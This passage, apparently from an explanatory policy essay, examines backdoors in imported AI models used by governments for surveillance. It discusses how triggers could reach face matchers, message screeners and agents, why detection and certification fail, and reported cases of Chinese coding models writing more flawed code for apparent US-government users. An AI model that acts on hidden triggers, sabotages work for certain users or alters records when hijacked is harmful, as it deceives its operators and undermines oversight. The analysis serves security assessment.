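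This test certificate covers a model's normal answers. Random questions would rarely include a trigger, and even if one did, the model would probably pass, because the rule allows up to 100 bad answers.

The document is also, in small part, a training certificate, because the provider must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand and find at least 96 per cent of them acceptable. A sample of that size would almost certainly miss the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in the Anthropic poisoning experiment.

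The EU act excludes systems used only for national security, and the Chinese measures behind the sampling rules apply to services for the public. A security service that imports a model for its own use may therefore have to meet a lower standard than a company that sells a chatbot.

### Where a trigger can get in

To use a backdoor, somebody has to get a trigger into the model's inputs. For most surveillance systems this is easy, because the people under surveillance produce the inputs. Anyone can walk past a camera or send a message, and a system that reads social media takes in posts from anywhere in the world. Foreign telephone companies, platforms and partner agencies may also supply data, and any of them could insert a trigger without the sender's knowledge.

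| System | Who can supply a trigger | What one activation could change | Whether anybody would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face matcher on street cameras | Anyone who walks past, if the trigger survives the camera | A wanted person goes unreported, or officers stop an innocent one | Officers can check a false match, but not a missing one |
| Message screener | Anyone who can send a message | A message passes | Only if an officer happens to read it |
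| Agent with access to police records | Anyone whose email, document or web page the agent reads | The agent alters, deletes or sends out records, as far as its permissions allow | Probably, if the agent cannot change the logs |
| Isolated archive search | Someone whose writing is already in the files, or an insider | The search omits or misreports a file | Rarely, unless somebody searches by another method |

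The archive tool is less exposed because nobody can add to a closed collection from outside. Matsuoka notes that a model on an isolated computer cannot contact its maker, even if its weights contain a backdoor for that purpose. But isolation protects better against leaks than against wrong answers. If the archive holds intercepted letters, people the ministry once watched wrote part of it, and one of them may have included a trigger years before the ministry bought the model. The attacker would have needed to know the key by then, so this is unlikely for old files and more plausible for an archive that grows every week.

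### Who could hold the key

The examiner cannot tell from the model who besides the supplier might have a key. An employee could have planted a backdoor without the company's knowledge, or an intelligence service could have forced the company to hand over a key. Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance* lists the parts of the supply chain that the US National Security Agency tells buyers to consider: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services. Several of these give the people who work on them a chance to plant a backdoor. The ministry's own staff also have that chance if they fine-tune the model.

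Because the signature backdoor is non-replicable, a supplier who holds the key can sell triggering messages one at a time without sharing the key, and can keep selling them after a smuggler is arrested.

Suppose a government uses an imported model to identify dissidents from their messages and faces. A foreign keyholder would have political power, since it could hide its own agents from that government or make the system report a loyal official as an enemy. Most of the people under surveillance would have no key and would gain nothing from the backdoor. A model without a backdoor would not protect them either, since the government could use it against them just as effectively. A harm-limit certificate for such a system should therefore state whose harm it counts, because an official may consider a wrongful arrest a minor harm.

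The ministry's best chance of discovering that someone has used a backdoor may come from unrelated police work. When officers arrest a smuggler on other evidence, the examiner can run the smuggler's old messages through the screener again and compare the verdicts with those of another model. This works only if the ministry has stored the messages. Since it cannot know whose will matter, it would have to keep everybody's, which is a serious intrusion.

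### What secrecy does to a certificate

Ministries have some good reasons to keep their tests secret. A supplier that knows which scanner the examiner uses can prepare for it, and a published watch list would warn the people on it. But a court or a parliamentary committee that sees only the signed page cannot repeat the tests or learn what they left out.

Secrecy also protects the keyholder. Outsiders who don't know who is on the watch list cannot notice that the matcher never reports a certain person. People the system wrongly flags may never learn that a model was involved. Two countries that bought the same model cannot compare suspicious messages if both classify them. An attacker also has fewer people to bribe if only a few in the ministry know how the examination went.

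Public access to the US government's assessments of AI models can change quickly. In June 2026, Trump administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government put a new executive order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Analysts expected CAISI to share less with the public and other researchers if security agencies gained more control. CAISI did publish its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China issued a joint report on Chinese models with a classified annex, so the public cannot weigh any evidence the annex contains.

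A ministry could keep its tests secret from the supplier and still let a judge or an independent inspector check them afterwards. Before the examination, it could publish fingerprints of the model file and the test set. Matching these to the file and tests it later showed the inspector would prove that the ministry had not swapped the model or dropped tests the model failed. The inspector would have to be free to report that the evidence does not support the certificate.

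### Must the ministry assume the risk?

Goldwasser and colleagues concluded from their proofs in 2022 that the risks of a planted backdoor "must be assumed" whenever somebody uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer. Choudhary and colleagues similarly conclude that detection has fundamental limits, and they want researchers to focus on neutralising backdoors instead.

If the buyer has the weights, this reading goes further than the proofs. The signature backdoor can be added to any classifier, but an examiner who has the weights can see its circuit. The backdoors that withstand inspection apply only to particular kinds of network, or depend on a reference distribution that the buyer may reject. For an ordinary language model, the examiner has to accept the risk of a backdoor because no known test can rule one out. That is a weaker reason than a proof that no efficient test exists.

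The opposing view starts from the lack of known cases. American officials fear that Chinese models contain hidden backdoors that could steal users' information, but Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that nobody has shown this with solid evidence. Matsuoka argues that an experiment in which researchers poison a model themselves is not evidence that a vendor poisoned its release. He searched the public evidence up to early August 2026 and found no complete attack, from dormant mechanism to coordinated destruction.

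Cruder attacks also take fewer resources. A company that runs the model on its own servers can keep the messages customers send, as Matsuoka points out. An attacker who wants a name off the watch list can bribe a clerk. Someone who wants to misuse an agent may be able to hijack one that has no backdoor with a well-written email. Attackers can also use AI to break in directly. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the intruder who breached several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 used an open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model.

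These arguments lower the estimate for some backdoors more than for others. Many people have downloaded and studied the popular open-weight models, so a carelessly made backdoor would have had some chance of being found. But studying a model would not reveal a backdoor that leaves no trace, so the lack of discoveries is hardly evidence against one.

The risk of being caught also affects the choice between a crude backdoor and a well-hidden one. A crude backdoor takes little work, but a supplier could lose all its foreign customers if it were discovered. A well-hidden one takes more skill and removes much of that risk. Few attackers would do the extra work to alter a chatbot's restaurant recommendations, but a foreign intelligence service might do it to control another state's watch list, especially if it expected to use the system for ten years. At present, the service could not get a provable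 guarantee that a backdoor in a language model with ordinary weights is undetectable, but it might settle for one that defeats the known scanners.

So both sides can be right about different questions. The ministry has no evidence that its supplier planted a backdoor, but it also has no test that would justify treating the risk as zero. It can reasonably buy the model for uses where the harm would be small and refuse it for uses where a single activation could do great damage.

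### An honest supplier cannot clear itself

The theorems that imply a dishonest supplier can escape detection also hurt honest suppliers. If a test can hardly distinguish backdoored models from clean ones, passing it does little to show that an honest supplier's model is clean. Suppose a test passes 95 per cent of honest models and 94.9 per cent of backdoored ones. For a ministry that puts the chance of a backdoor at 5 per cent, a pass lowers the figure to 4.995 per cent. A ministry that starts at 50 per cent ends at 49.97 per cent. After examining the same file, the two ministries disagree almost as much as before.

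A supplier that planted a backdoor could prove it by publishing the key and showing that it works, but an honest supplier can't prove that it has no key. Opening its files wouldn't be enough, since a dishonest supplier could open the same files and leave the key out. With the frozen-layer construction of 2026, even unlimited computing power at the ministry would hardly help the honest supplier prove this.

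Tests of Chinese coding models illustrate the deadlock. In May 2026, Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consultancy, ran more than 2,800 trials on four Chinese models and an American one. According to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026), three of the Chinese models wrote code with more security flaws when the user appeared to work for the US government. On one task, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder produced about 130 per cent more flaws than for a neutral user. The fourth Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, scored best overall of the five. In October, Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, reported a smaller effect from a different comparison, in which Qwen3-Coder's code was 19 per cent more likely to be hackable when the customer was an American defence contractor.

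Booz Allen stated that its evidence did not show backdoors or deliberate insertion. As with DeepSeek-R1, a government can refuse to use Qwen3-Coder without knowing the cause of the difference. But no known inspection of the weights would establish whether anybody at Alibaba intended it.

The House Homeland Security Committee's report finds that Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. Uren calls this part "a bit handwavy" and says that hard-to-detect risks presumably exist in any AI system. He is right that the argument is not specific to Chinese companies. The proofs apply equally to an American supplier or a domestic contractor, so a government that trusts one supplier more than another must base that trust on something other than the weights, such as who can put pressure on the company and whether a court could punish it.

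Some governments now exclude models by origin instead of examining them one by one. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that a Department of Homeland Security order already bars DeepSeek from federal civilian systems, and that congressional committees want to extend the ban to all Chinese models. The government made the order public in October 2026, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Help Net Security notes that every generative AI service in China needs approval from the country's internet regulator, which has approved no leading American model.

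A ban needs no finding about any particular model, so a supplier cannot overturn it by passing tests. But it is hard to apply, because companies adapt and rename open-weight models. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on the Chinese Kimi K2.5, and a buyer who looked only at the seller's nationality would have taken it for an American product. A derived model also does not always keep the original's traits. Semafor describes an experiment in which the American company CTGT trained a new model on answers from a DeepSeek model. The original model's answers denied that there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model's answers acknowledged the evidence. The experiment concerned censorship, and a backdoor might behave differently.

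An honest supplier can do more for its reputation if it starts before training. It can let the buyer help draw the random numbers, disclose the data and allow outsiders to repeat the steps. It is too late for a model already trained with random numbers the supplier chose itself, because a supplier that cheated could give the same account of where the numbers came from.
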